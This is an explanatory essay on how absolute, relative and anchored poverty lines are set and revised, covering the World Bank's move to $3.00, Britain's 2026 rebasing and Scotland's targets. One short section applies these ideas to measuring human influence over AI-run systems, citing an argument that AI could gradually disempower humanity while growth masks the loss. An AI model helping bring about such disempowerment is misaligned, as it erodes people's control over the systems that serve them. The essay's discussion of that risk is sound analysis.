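# Absolute and Relative Poverty Lines, and What They Imply for Measuring Human Influence over AI-Run Systems

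## What a poverty line holds constant

A poverty line is the level of income or consumption below which statisticians count a person as poor. Most governments have one for their own population, and the World Bank, which publishes the standard figures on world poverty, has one for the whole world. The United Nations uses the World Bank's line to track its goal of ending extreme poverty by 2030. The number of people below any poverty line can change because incomes have changed or because somebody has moved the line, and nobody can tell which from the count alone.

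Raising a poverty line by more than inflation can add hundreds of millions of people to the count. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line from $2.15 to $3.00 per person per day. According to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), the new line put 817 million people in extreme poverty in 2024. If the line had only kept up with inflation, the 2024 count from the same data would have been about 540 million.

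Officials know this, and it affects what they do. Fisher (1995), in *Is There Such a Thing as an Absolute Poverty Line Over Time?*, examined the records of a US government committee that reviewed the American line in 1968 and 1969. The committee's main objection to a higher line was that more people would count as poor. The Johnson administration had just boasted that the number of poor people had fallen by 5.6 million in three years. The higher line, which was not adopted, would have added 2.8 million back.

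### The headcount rate and the poverty gap

Write z(t) for the poverty line in year t, y for what a person has to live on in that year, and N for the size of the population. The headcount rate is the share of the population below the line:

H(t) = (number of people with y below z(t)) ÷ N

The poverty gap also takes in how far below the line people are. Each poor person's shortfall becomes a fraction of the line, and the average runs over the whole population, with everyone above the line counting as zero:

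G(t) = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (z(t) − y) ÷ z(t), over everyone below the line

In a village of five people with daily incomes of 2, 5, 10, 14 and 30, two people fall below a poverty line of 6, so the headcount rate is 40 percent. Their shortfalls are 4 and 1, or four sixths and one sixth of the line. These add up to five sixths, which divided among all five people gives a poverty gap of about 17 percent. If the poorest villager's income falls from 2 to 1, the headcount rate stays at 40 percent, but the poverty gap rises to 20 percent.

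These definitions come from *Calculating survey estimates of poverty and inequality*, part of the World Bank's methods handbook. In *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) explain that the measures all follow from a single formula they invented. The formula raises each poor person's fractional shortfall to a power and averages the results over the whole population. With a power of 0, every poor person scores 1, which gives the headcount rate. A power of 1 gives the poverty gap, and higher powers put more weight on the very poorest.

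### Measuring what people have

Rich countries mostly use income after tax for y, while most low- and middle-income countries use total household consumption, including the food a household grows for itself. The World Bank's *Constructing welfare aggregates* gives practical reasons for the split. Measuring income takes only a handful of survey questions, but it is hard to do accurately where many people work for themselves or outside the formal economy. Measuring consumption takes a much longer questionnaire, but consumption varies less from year to year.

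Income and consumption give different results, especially for the poorest people. A pensioner who lives on savings may have no income and still eat well, whereas nobody survives on zero consumption. Poverty rates therefore tend to be higher when a survey measures income. The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* reports that a family of six right at the $3.00 line spends $675 a month in 2026 prices, and that a family that spends this much typically has an income of about $810.

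The measured poverty rate also depends on how the survey asks about consumption. When India's 2004–05 survey asked people to recall their consumption over the past 30 days, the official poverty rate was 27.5 percent. With a mix of recall periods, up to a year for non-food items, it was 21.8 percent. A poverty count can therefore change even when neither people's circumstances nor the line has changed. Between March and September of this year, World Bank (2026) cut its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2024 from 846.8 million to 824.3 million, mainly because a new survey for South Asia replaced an extrapolation. The line was $3.00 in both estimates.

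Household size also matters, because people who live together share a roof and a kitchen, so a family of four does not need four times what one person needs. Many statistical offices correct for this by dividing household income by a weighted number of members. *How low income is measured in households below average income*, a British government guide, gives the first adult a weight of 0.67, every other person aged 14 or over 0.33, and each younger child 0.2. A couple without children therefore counts as 1. An income of £300 a week stays at £300 for that couple, but is adjusted to £214 for a couple with two young children and to £448 for someone living alone. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, uses weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, which is practically the same scale except that a single adult, rather than a couple, counts as 1.

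The World Bank just divides by the number of people. That gives the family of four half as much per person as the childless couple, while the British weights give it 71 percent as much. The Bank defends its method by arguing that very poor people have little scope to save by sharing, and that countries do not agree on which weights to use. Both methods also assume that everyone in a household gets a fair share, but the Bank cites evidence that women often get less.

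The last thing to account for is prices. A nominal amount is a number of dollars, and a real amount is what those dollars buy. American prices rose by about 11 percent between 2017 and 2021, so $2.38 in 2021 bought roughly what $2.15 had bought in 2017. A line raised from $2.15 to $2.38 over those years would have risen in nominal terms but stayed the same in real terms. The same correction applies between places. Someone who pays 50 cents for a kilo of rice in the countryside is no poorer, in terms of rice, than someone who pays a dollar for it in the city. To compare countries, the World Bank converts currencies at purchasing power parity (PPP), a rate that equalises what the money buys.

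### Three families of line

How the poverty line, z, should change from one year to the next depends on what its designers want to hold constant.

A fixed line rises only with prices, so its purchasing power stays the same. The British statistician Arthur Bowley argued for such a line in 1915, writing that the exact standard matters little "if it is kept rigidly unchanged from time to time" (quoted in Ravallion 2019, *On Measuring Global Poverty*). The official American line works this way, and the World Bank's line is meant to. Many writers call such lines absolute.

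A relative line stays at a fixed proportion of typical income, usually the median. Half the population has more than the median and half has less. Statisticians prefer it to the mean because a few very high incomes can pull the mean far above what most people have. In the village above, the median is 10 and the mean is 12.2. If the richest villager's income rose from 30 to 300, the mean would jump to 66.2 and the median would still be 10. The European Union sets its line at 60 percent of the median, and Eurostat warns in *At-risk-of-poverty rate* (2025) that the result shows low income compared with other residents, not necessarily a low standard of living.

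A basic-needs budget holds constant a family's ability to meet certain named needs. Someone lists the goods and services a family must have, prices them, and uses the total as the line. The total rises if rents rise, even when other prices do not, or if the list gets longer. It can also become more expensive to meet the same need. In Fisher's example, once most people own cars and bus service gets worse, a poor family may have to buy a car to reach places it used to reach by bus.

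In practice the families overlap. The American line began as a kind of budget, three times the cost of a 1962 food plan, but officials have since updated it with a consumer price index, so it now behaves as a fixed line. The British government publishes a count of "absolute low income" whose line is 60 percent of the median income in one reference year, adjusted afterwards for inflation. This is an anchored line, meaning a relative line that became fixed when it stopped following the median. To tell which family a line belongs to, one therefore has to look at the rule for updating it rather than the source of its first number.

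Suppose the village adopts both a fixed line of 6 and a relative line at 60 percent of the median income, which is also 6 in the first year. Everyone's real income then either doubles or halves.

| Incomes in the village | Fixed line | Headcount rate (gap) | Relative line | Headcount rate (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year: 2, 5, 10, 14, 30 | 6 | 40% (17%) | 6 | 40% (17%) |
| All double: 4, 10, 20, 28, 60 | 6 | 20% (7%) | 12 | 40% (17%) |
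| All halve: 1, 2.5, 5, 7, 15 | 6 | 60% (32%) | 3 | 40% (17%) |

With the fixed line, poverty falls by half when everyone gets richer and rises when everyone gets poorer. With the relative line, poverty stays the same in both cases because nobody's income has changed relative to anyone else's. A line based on a budget for a list of needs could behave like either one, depending on what the list costs. If the list cost 6 in the first year and still costs 6 after incomes double, one villager cannot afford it. If rents have risen faster than other prices and the list now costs 11, two villagers cannot afford it.

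Outside made-up villages, too, a group's real income can rise while its relative position falls. In the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, average consumption worldwide goes from $13 a day in 1990 to $22 in 2026, while the average among people in extreme poverty goes from $1.80 to $1.95. The extreme poor of 2026 can buy slightly more than those of 1990, but their average consumption has fallen from about 14 percent of the world average to about 9 percent. Part of this fall is built into the comparison, because anyone whose consumption passes $3.00 a day leaves the group, so the group's average can never reach $3.00. The figures describe whoever is below the line in a given year, and they understate the gains of the people who were below it in 1990.

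Economists sum up how a line responds to general prosperity in one number, the income elasticity of the line:

elasticity = (percentage change in the line) ÷ (percentage change in typical income)

with both changes in real terms. When the village's incomes doubled, the median rose by 100 percent, the fixed line by nothing and the relative line by 100 percent. The elasticity is therefore 0 for a fixed line and 1 for a relative line, the values that *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank textbook, also gives. A basic-needs budget has no elasticity that one could state in advance, because it depends on what happens to the list and to the prices of the things on it.

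The two values reflect opposite views of what makes a person badly off. Ravallion writes the line as a function z(m, p, x, u), where m is typical income in the country, p is prices, x is a person's characteristics and circumstances, and u is the level of welfare below which someone is poor. The aim is to hold u constant for everybody. If a person's welfare doesn't depend on what other people earn, m drops out and the line is fixed. If welfare depends only on how a person compares with others, the line is a constant share of m. Ravallion finds neither assumption believable. People need more money to take part in the life of a rich society than of a poor one, which counts against the fixed line. But someone who has twice as much to eat is better off even if the neighbours also have twice as much, which counts against a line that is a constant share of m.

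### Why the choice matters for AI

The same choice arises in measuring people's influence over AI-run systems, meaning how far they can understand, direct, contest and reverse what a system does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, through many small handovers of work and decisions to AI. The paper reasons from incentives and does not measure a decline. It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. It warns that growth and apparent prosperity could hide the relative kind. A badly chosen reference point could hide it too. When every income in the village halved, the relative headcount rate stayed at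 40 percent. Similarly, if everyone's influence over AI-run systems halved over twenty years, and inspectors judged each person's influence against what was typical that year, they would find the same share of people falling short at the end as at the beginning.

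## National lines fixed in real terms

Britain and the European Union both publish poverty counts with an anchored line, which is 60 percent of the median income in a reference year, adjusted in every other year for the change in prices. If b is the reference year, m(b) the median income in that year and P(t) the price index in year t, the line is

z(t) = 0.6 × m(b) × P(t) ÷ P(b)

Suppose the median is £500 a week in the reference year, which puts the line at £300. Ten years later, prices have risen by 25 percent and the median has risen to £750. The fixed line is now £375, so a household on £400 is above it. A relative line would be £450, and the same household would count as poor. Statisticians can instead convert everyone's income into reference-year prices. The household's £400 then becomes £320, which they compare with the original £300.

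### Whose prices?

Once the reference year is set, only the price index moves the line, and small differences between indices add up. If one index rises by a percentage point a year more than another, it gives a line about 15 percent higher after 14 years. Britain has switched indices once. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which publishes the British figures, used versions of the Retail Prices Index until the National Statistician advised against it. Since the 2014/15 edition it has used versions of the Consumer Prices Index.

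Any national index follows the price of an average basket of goods, and poor households don't buy the average basket. This mattered a lot in 2022/23, when energy prices rose sharply. Energy made up 4 percent of all household spending apart from housing costs, but 7 percent for the poorest fifth of households. *Living standards, poverty and inequality in the UK* (2024), a report by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, measured the effect on the poverty count. It used a 2019/20 spending survey to estimate an inflation rate for each household, based on what it bought, and then modelled how inflation varied with income, type of housing, the presence of pensioners and the number of families in the home. It used this model to assign an inflation rate to every household in the official income survey, then restated each household's income in 2021/22 prices and compared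 it with the usual fixed line.

With average inflation, absolute poverty after housing costs rose by 520,000 people in 2022/23, to 17.9 percent. With household-specific inflation, it rose by 730,000, to 18.2 percent. The official rate for pensioners fell by 0.2 percentage points, but their rate rose by 0.4 points when the researchers used the inflation that pensioners actually faced. Using household-specific inflation also changed a slight fall in relative poverty to a slight rise, although relative poverty normally doesn't depend on a price index.

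Part of the problem is that a standard price index weights each household by its spending, so it better reflects the inflation faced by people who spend a lot. The problem was not limited to 2022/23. IFS had earlier found that accounting for differences in inflation since 2010/11 would have added about 300,000 people to the absolute poverty count for 2013/14. IFS still stops short of recommending household-specific inflation rates for routine use, because they require a lot of data and a choice of reference year for spending, and because rich and poor households face similar inflation in most years. That seems reasonable for a single year's figures, but if a line runs for 14 years without a reset, a persistent difference of half a percentage point a year would leave it about 7 percent too low for the people it is meant to describe.

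### Eurostat's anchored rate

Eurostat's main poverty indicator uses a relative line, but Eurostat also publishes an "at-risk-of-poverty rate anchored at a fixed moment in time". According to *EU statistics on income and living conditions (EU-SILC) methodology* (2023), Eurostat takes each country's relative line in a base year and raises it with the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices, which member states compile by common rules. Any difference between the anchored line and the current relative line reflects the change in living standards since the base year.

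The methodology lists two base years, 2005 and 2008. Eurostat intends to change the base year at regular intervals, but when it added 2008 it kept the 2005 version as a separate dataset. A researcher can therefore follow either line without a jump caused by the change of base year.

### Britain moves its reference year

On 26 March 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions moved the reference year for the British count of "absolute low income" from 2010/11 to 2024/25, the financial year that ended in March 2025.

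DWP calculates each rate twice, before and after subtracting housing costs such as rent and mortgage interest. The last rates on the old basis, in DWP's *Households Below Average Income* (2025), were 15 percent before housing costs and 18 percent after, for 2023/24. The first on the new basis, in DWP's *Households Below Average Income* (2026), were 16 and 20 percent, for 2024/25. Anyone who puts the two editions side by side will see poverty going up. But DWP also recalculated 2023/24 on the new basis, and compared with that, both rates fell by 1 point. (The fall is within the survey's margin of error.)

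Diana Johnson, a minister in the department, told Parliament that the reference year changes every 10 to 15 years so that it "remains relevant to modern-day incomes". Johnson (2026) added that the latest change would raise the reported level of absolute poverty but not alter the main trends.

DWP's reports give a more technical reason. The figures come from a survey of about 16,000 households, and people often fail to report benefits they receive. According to IFS, government records showed 12 percent of families on universal credit, the main working-age benefit, in 2022/23, but only 9 percent of families in the survey reported it. DWP now looks up respondents' benefits in its own records. For 2023/24 this raised measured income by 9.8 percent at the 10th percentile, the income that a tenth of the population falls below, and by 2.9 percent at the median. If DWP had compared these fuller incomes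 with a line based on the less complete incomes of 2010/11, many people would have moved above the line only because more of their benefits were counted.

DWP couldn't recalculate the 2010/11 median with the new method, because it has enough linked records only from 2018/19 onwards. The change in method therefore forced it to give up the old reference year, but the choice of the latest year, 2024/25, rests on the minister's reason. DWP could have used 2021/22, for which it already had linked data. The real median before housing costs was about 2 percent lower that year, so a line based on it would have been about 2 percent lower too.

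### Two changes at once

The benefit records lowered the count and the newer line raised it. DWP warns that the two effects can't be completely separated, since there is no 2024/25 median without linked records. Its tables still allow a rough split, although one column seems to have the wrong label. The methodology report for DWP's *Households Below Average Income* (2026) gives 23 percent as the 2023/24 rate for children with the old line and the old data, but DWP had published 26 percent a year earlier. The column is also too low for working-age adults and pensioners. It implies that the change of basis added at least 5 points for each of the three age groups, which is inconsistent with the increase of between 2 and 4 points that the report's text gives for the whole population.

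The column makes sense if it really shows the old line applied to the new data. On that reading, absolute poverty after housing costs in 2023/24 looks like this:

| Group | Old line, survey answers only | Old line, linked records (probable) | New line, linked records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 26% | 23% | 30% |
| Working-age adults | 17% | 15% | 20% |
| Pensioners | 13% | 9% | 15% |

For children, then, better data lowered the figure by about 3 points and the newer line raised it by about 7. DWP's charts for the whole population also show the two effects working in opposite directions, with the newer line having the larger effect.

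### Why the two rates coincide in 2024/25

In 2024/25 the absolute and relative rates are identical, at 16 percent before housing costs and 20 percent after, because 2024/25 is the reference year. The price term in the formula equals 1 in that year, so both lines are 60 percent of that year's median.

The lines differ in other years. In 2024/25 prices, median income after housing costs rose from £593 a week in 2023/24 to £623 in 2024/25. The relative line therefore rose from about £356 to £374, while the new fixed line was £374 in both years. The relative rate rose from 19 to 20 percent, though the increase before rounding was less than half a point, and the absolute rate fell by 1 point.

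*Child poverty stats explainer* (2026), from the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, accepts that a fixed line needs a new base from time to time, but predicts that because of the coincidence "little can be said about absolute poverty this year". This is right about the level of absolute poverty, which adds no information to the relative rate. It is too pessimistic about the trend, because DWP's recalculated figures go back to 2021/22.

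Before 2021/22, the published series still uses the 2010/11 line and survey answers alone. DWP had planned to extend the new basis back to 2018/19 on 30 June 2026, but it found a problem in the data during final checks. DWP's *Households Below Average Income (HBAI) statistics* now gives March 2027 as the date. A chart of British absolute poverty since the 1990s therefore switches from a lower line to a higher one. The Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016 requires an absolute measure based on 2010/11, which DWP now reads as 2024/25 for the recalculated years.

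### How a fixed line falls behind

The British move shows a problem that any fixed line has when incomes grow. If the real median rises by 1.5 percent a year, a line that started at 60 percent of the median is worth only 49 percent of it after 14 years. By then, fewer people would recognise the standard of living it describes as the edge of poverty. To get back to 60 percent, the government has to raise the line by 23 percent at once, and everyone with an income between the old line and the new one is then counted as poor. The American committee of 1968 was unwilling to make such a large change.

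In Britain the absolute and relative poverty lines diverged more slowly because incomes grew slowly. By 2023/24, on the old basis, the absolute poverty rate after housing costs was 18 percent and the relative rate was 21 percent.

A fixed line that is regularly reset to 60 percent of the latest median is really a relative line that moves in jumps. Its income elasticity is 0 between resets but 1 over the long run, because from one reset to the next it changes by the same percentage as the median. If the real median had fallen since the reference year, a reset would lower the line, and some people would leave the poverty count without being any better off.

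### Does an overlap solve the problem?

Statisticians often deal with a break in a series by publishing both versions for some of the same years. DWP has done this for 2021/22. According to its methodology report, years on either side can be compared by adding the change up to 2021/22 in the old series to the change since then in the new one.

Its worked example is the number of children in relative low income after housing costs. The old series shows a rise of 627,051 between 2010/11 and 2021/22, and the new one a further rise of 76,242 by 2024/25, for a total of about 700,000. Subtracting the old count for 2010/11 from the new count for 2024/25 would give 429,000, because the linked records removed about 274,000 children from the 2021/22 count. The overlap between the series allows the two rises to be added here because the line is 60 percent of the current median in both, and only the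 data have changed. The trend is still somewhat uncertain, since IFS notes that only three years of figures exist in both versions. It also expects more revisions, including extra weight for benefit recipients, who are still under-represented in the survey.

When a fixed line has been moved, adding the changes in the poverty rate measured against the old and new lines can give an impossible total, even with perfect data. Suppose a village of five people has real incomes of 5, 5, 7, 8 and 12, which rise to 7, 7, 8, 8 and 14 by the overlap year and to 10, 10, 10, 10 and 16 by the last year. The old line is 6 and the new line is 9.

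| | First year | Overlap year | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the old line of 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Below the new line of 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The old series shows a fall of two people in poverty up to the overlap year, and the new series shows a fall of four after it. Adding these gives six people leaving poverty, more than the village's five residents, because two villagers crossed both lines and are counted twice. The correct total is two with the old line and four with the new one.

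Counting against both lines in every year, using the same data throughout, keeps each trend intact, but it produces two poverty rates, one of them measured against an increasingly distant standard. Eurostat's separate datasets come close to this approach. Britain has no such pair of rates for the whole period, and *Low income poverty projections for children, FYE 2026 to FYE 2031* (2026) moves DWP's forecasts to the new line as well.

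Scotland needs the old line because a Scottish law sets a target of fewer than 5 percent of children in absolute poverty by 2030/31, measured with the 2010/11 line. Scottish officials have told CPAG that they will keep calculating that rate. But they will have to compare incomes that include linked benefits with a line that predates the linking, and the Fraser of Allander Institute (2026), a Scottish economic research centre, says it isn't clear how anyone will judge the target. If the better data affect Scotland's figures as they seem to have affected Britain's, the change in data alone will bring the measured rate a few percentage points closer to the target.

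In 2025 BBC News' *Scotland misses targets on reducing child poverty* reported that the relative rate for 2023/24 was 22 percent, which missed the interim target of 18 percent. Using the revised data, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation (JRF), a charity that studies poverty, now finds that Scotland probably met the target. JRF's *How improved data affects the Scottish child poverty reduction targets* urges caution, because single-year figures for Scotland fluctuate and the 2024/25 rate was back at 21 percent.

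Oxfam Scotland's *Progress on child poverty too little and too slow* reports that absolute child poverty has risen to 23 percent, "hugely above" the 5 percent target. This is higher than the relative rate of 21 percent. The 2010/11 line is lower than the relative line, so it can't give a higher poverty rate. The 23 percent was therefore almost certainly measured with the new line, and the target set with the old one.

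## The World Bank's international line and its revisions

Since 1990 the World Bank has replaced its international poverty line five times. Each time, after a new round of data on prices around the world, it recalculated the line from the national lines of poor countries instead of just adjusting the old figure for inflation. This requires a way to compare prices between countries and a rule for combining many governments' lines into one, neither of which a British or American line needs.

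### Comparing prices between countries

People in Ethiopia earn and spend birr, so applying a poverty line set in dollars requires an exchange rate. Market rates are a poor choice because they mainly reflect the prices of goods that countries trade. Haircuts and many other services cost much less in poor countries, where wages are low, so a dollar exchanged at the market rate buys more there than in the United States.

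The World Bank uses purchasing power parities (PPPs) instead of market exchange rates. They come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), a statistical project with an office at the Bank, under the authority of the UN Statistical Commission. For the latest round, 176 countries supplied prices for 2021. Suppose a basket that costs $10 in the United States costs 200 shillings in another country. The PPP is then 20 shillings to the dollar, and a line of $3.00 a day becomes 60 shillings a day, even if banks there give 40 shillings for a dollar. Someone on that line can buy what $3.00 buys in the United States, which is half of what a tourist could buy locally after changing $3.00 at a bank.

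For years other than the year of the price round, the Bank relies on each country's own consumer price index. If r is the year of the round, z(r) the line in that year's PPP dollars, PPP(j, r) the conversion rate for country j, and P(j, t) that country's price index in year t, the line in local currency is

z(j, t) = z(r) × PPP(j, r) × P(j, t) ÷ P(j, r)

This is the formula for an anchored line, apart from the conversion rate. A vintage is the set of estimates that use the same round of PPPs. Within a vintage, the line keeps its purchasing power in every country, to the extent that the national price indices are accurate.

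The PPPs are also imperfect, because the ICP asks for national average prices but many of the prices come from towns. *Assessing the Impact of the 2017 PPPs on the International Poverty Line* (Jolliffe, Mahler and colleagues, 2022) reports that India collected 74 percent of its prices in urban areas in the 2011 round and 64 percent in the 2017 round. The Bank therefore estimates separate urban and rural PPPs for India, China and Indonesia.

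### From national lines to $3.00

The World Bank bases its international poverty line on what the governments of low-income countries typically regard as poverty, not on its own judgment of what a person needs.

Our World in Data illustrates this with Ethiopia, where the official poverty rate in 2015 was 23.5 percent, measured with a national line in birr. The Bank takes the Ethiopian household survey, with consumption already in PPP dollars per person, and finds the amount that 23.5 percent of the population does not exceed. It uses that amount, $2.59 a day in 2021 prices, as Ethiopia's line instead of converting the birr line. This reverses the usual poverty count, which starts with the line and finds the headcount rate.

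National poverty lines come in incompatible forms. Some governments set a line per person, others set one per adult equivalent, and many set different lines for different regions or household sizes. Working backwards from the poverty rate solves this by giving a single per-person figure for each country, in the same currency.

The Bank has built up 1,747 of these lines from 163 countries. For the international line, it picks one per country, the closest in time to the price round, and keeps those from countries that were low-income when they set the line. For the 2025 revision, this left 23 lines, ranging from about $1.50 to $5. The Bank rounded their median, $3.04 (Burkina Faso's line for 2022), to $3.00.

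A median normally protects against odd values, but this one is drawn from only a few countries. *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind the revision, reports that some of their lines cluster around $2.00 and others around $3.40. A few countries moving from one cluster to the other could shift the median a long way. The researchers tried other ways of combining the lines and got similar results.

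Errors in the PPPs can cancel out, because the Bank uses them to convert both the national lines and people's consumption. If the ICP overstated prices in all poor countries by the same percentage, the line and the consumption figures would be too low by the same factor, and the number of poor people would not change. An error distorts the count when it affects one country more than it affects the countries near the median.

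### Six versions of the line

*A Relative View of Global Poverty* (Tetteh-Baah, 2024) lists the rule behind each version of the line up to $2.15. The last column of the table shows how the poverty count changed when the Bank adopted each new version and any new price and survey data that came with it.

| Line | Prices of | Rule | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1985 | Chosen by inspecting the lines of 8 poor countries | First version |
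| $1.08 | 1993 | Median of 10 countries | No increase as large as for $1.25 or $3.00 |
| $1.25 | 2005 | Mean of 15 very poor countries | 400 to 500 million more |
| $1.90 | 2011 | Mean of the same 15, rounded from $1.88 | No increase as large as for $1.25 or $3.00 |
| $2.15 | 2017 | Median of 28 low-income countries | 15 million fewer in 2017 |
| $3.00 | 2021 | Median of 23 low-income countries, rounded from $3.04 | 125 million more in 2022 |

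The entries for $1.08 and $1.90 are based on a ranking by the economist Michalis Moatsos (2025). In *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again*, he ranks the 2025 increase second, behind the one that came with the 2005 prices.

The original $1-a-day line was a rough estimate. Researchers converted the poverty lines of some of the poorest countries into 1985 PPP dollars and noticed that six of the lines came to about $1 a day.

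When the Bank moved to the $1.25 line, it changed both the group of countries behind the line and the price data. Only Nepal and Tanzania remained from the old group. China, India, Indonesia and Thailand dropped out, and 13 of the 15 countries in the new group were African. The new prices came from the 2005 round of the ICP, which had changed how it linked prices in different regions. The economists Angus Deaton and Bettina Aten later argued that this round overstated prices in most of the developing world. Deaton calculated that the new line and prices together added half a billion people to the count for 1993, while Moatsos puts the increase at 400 million. Jolliffe and colleagues, who work at the Bank, accept that the increase reflected both real corrections and changes in method.

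After that the Bank tried to keep the line's real value constant. For $1.90 it converted the same 15 national lines with the new PPPs. For $2.15 it instead put all the lines in the same units, used every low-income country, replaced the old lines, which dated mostly from the 1990s, and took the median rather than the mean. These choices hardly affected the result. The median rounds to $2.15 for any group from the 11 poorest countries to the 41 poorest, and the old 15-country method would have given $2.08. Keeping the 2017 global poverty rate unchanged would have required a line of $2.17.

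The world total changed little, even though the rates for some countries changed a lot. Angola's poverty rate for 2017 fell from 45 to 27 percent, while Ghana's rose from 12 to 25 percent and Uzbekistan's from 13 to 34 percent. The line had risen by 13 percent, so a country's rate fell if its measured consumption in PPP dollars rose by more than that, and Angola's rose by 80 percent. Angola had priced only 18 percent of the items on the ICP's list in 2011, compared with 35 percent in 2017, so the older figure may well have been less accurate.

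### What raised the line in 2025

In June 2025 the line rose by 85 cents, or 40 percent, to $3.00. American inflation explains only about 23 cents of this and would alone have brought the line to $2.38. The new PPPs also showed lower prices in low-income countries than the old ones, so a national line in local currency converted into more PPP dollars. With the same national lines as before, inflation and the new PPPs together would have brought the line to $2.46. The remaining 54 cents came mostly from higher national lines. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) attributes 35 cents to prices and 50 cents to the rest, apparently because it rounds $2.46 to $2.50.

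Several countries near the middle of the list had raised their lines a great deal. Burkina Faso's went from $2.16 to $3.04, Togo's from $2.17 to $3.51 and Mali's from $1.95 to $3.41, although part of each increase is inflation. The main reason was a change in household surveys, mostly in West Africa. Interviewers now use longer, more detailed questionnaires that record consumption the older surveys missed, such as meals outside the home. Most low-income countries set their lines by adding the cost of a food basket to an allowance for everything else, which they base on recorded household spending. When a survey records more non-food spending, the allowance and the line both rise.

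The revision raised the Bank's estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2024 by 125 million, the net result of two larger changes in opposite directions. The earlier estimate was 692 million. With the new surveys and PPPs, and a line raised only for American inflation, to $2.38, the figure drops to about 540 million. The consumption level at the top of the world's poorest tenth turned out to be 16 percent higher in real terms than the Bank had thought. Raising the line to $3.00 then adds about 277 million people, for a total of 817 million.

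India accounts for much of the decrease. Its 2022–23 survey replaced the 30-day recall period with a mix of shorter and longer ones, and recorded more consumption. Moatsos reports, from the Bank's working paper, that the new Indian data lowered the global count for 2021 by 125 million, while the new PPPs added 48 million Indians, for a net fall of 77 million. This probably explains why he puts the worldwide increase at 200 million and the Bank at 125 million. If the global count rose by 125 million while India's fell by 77 million, the count elsewhere must have risen by about 200 million.

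The World Bank's (2025) regional figures show the same shift. The revision lowered the 2022 estimate of the number of extremely poor people in South Asia from 186 million to 142 million. It raised the estimate for Sub-Saharan Africa from 448 million to 559 million, and for East Asia and the Pacific from 20 million to 54 million.

The Indian data are in dispute. The India Forum's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* lists poverty estimates for 2022–23 that range from 2.4 to 26.4 percent of the population. The Bank's figure at the $3.00 line is 5.3 percent, near the bottom of that range. India has about 1.4 billion people, so each percentage point changes the world total by about 14 million.

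Neither 540 million nor 817 million is an accurate count of the people who are extremely poor by the old standard. If the Bank had kept the line at $2.38 while surveys got better at recording consumption, some people would have left the count only because interviewers asked better questions. The British government had the same problem when it added benefit records to its income survey. But the Bank applies $3.00 everywhere, including in countries that still use less detailed surveys. There the line has risen without a matching rise in measured consumption, so some people are counted as poor who would not be if interviewers used the better questionnaire. Some of the 111 million people added in Sub-Saharan Africa may be in this group. Working out how many would require both kinds of survey for the same households, in many more countries than have them.

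The Bank has since re-estimated the 2024 figure three times, keeping the line at $3.00. The count rose to about 839 million in September 2025 and to 847 million in March 2026, when a new survey of Pakistan raised the estimate for its region by 21 million (World Bank, 2026). In September 2026 it fell to 824 million. For 2026 the Bank projects 811 million, or 9.8 percent of the world's population. These revisions come from surveys, population figures and other data, and are small next to those of June 2025.

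### Advice to leave the line alone

The United Nations and the World Bank set their goals for 2030 when the line was $1.25 in 2005 prices. The Bank then asked a commission led by the British economist Anthony Atkinson for advice, including on what holding that line constant would mean. The Bank's *Commission on Global Poverty* page explains that the same dollar figure doesn't keep the same meaning because prices and exchange rates both change.

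There are at least three ways to hold the line constant, and they give different results. One can add American inflation, which would have turned $1.90 into $2.07 in 2017 and $2.15 into $2.38 in 2021. One can convert the same national lines with the new PPPs, which gives $2.46 for 2021. Or one can raise the line by as much as the new PPPs raised measured consumption in low-income countries, which was 21 percent on average between the 2017 and 2021 rounds and would have given about $2.60. The current line of $3.00 is 15 to 26 percent higher than these three figures for 2021.

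To get around the problem, the Atkinson Commission's October 2016 report recommended freezing the PPPs at their 2011 values until 2030 and updating the line in each country's own currency with the national price index (Recommendation 10, as summarised by the World Bank, 2016). In the formula above, r would stay at 2011 and only P(j, t) would change. The line would have had constant purchasing power within each country, even if later price rounds changed the estimated differences between countries.

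The Bank welcomed the recommendation but saw a trade-off. Freezing the PPPs protects the trend but also preserves any old mistakes about levels. In Angola, for example, frozen PPPs would have prevented the 18-point drop in the poverty rate that came with an update, but the Bank would have had to keep using a conversion rate from a round in which Angola had priced fewer than a fifth of the items.

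The Bank therefore reserved the right to adopt new PPPs if the ICP's methods had "substantially stabilized over at least two ICP rounds", a condition it didn't define precisely. In 2022 Jolliffe and colleagues argued that the condition had been met. In one test, they predicted each country's 2017 PPP by adjusting its PPP from an earlier round for the country's inflation relative to American inflation. If the ICP measures prices in the same way each time, the prediction should be close to the new PPP. On average, the actual PPPs were 82 percent of those predicted from the 2005 round and 97.5 percent of those predicted from the 2011 round. This is good evidence that the break came between 2005 and 2011, though it was Bank staff who judged whether the Bank had met its own condition.

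The condition covered only the PPPs, but most of the real increase in the line in 2025 came from national lines. The Bank recalculates the median of those lines whenever it adopts new PPPs, so the international line can rise a lot even when the new price round is consistent with the last one.

The Bank doesn't adopt every revision. Tetteh Baah and Lakner (2024) explained that it would skip a revised set of 2017 PPPs to avoid changing its estimates too often. But the ICP plans to publish PPPs for 2024 in 2027, along with revised ones for 2021. If the Bank follows its usual practice, the line could change once more before the 2030 deadline.

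### Does the line describe one standard of living?

The Atkinson Commission worried about changes over time. An older criticism is that $3.00 doesn't represent the same standard of living in different countries even at any one time. The economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge made this criticism in *How Not to Count the Poor* (2010), and Moatsos continues it.

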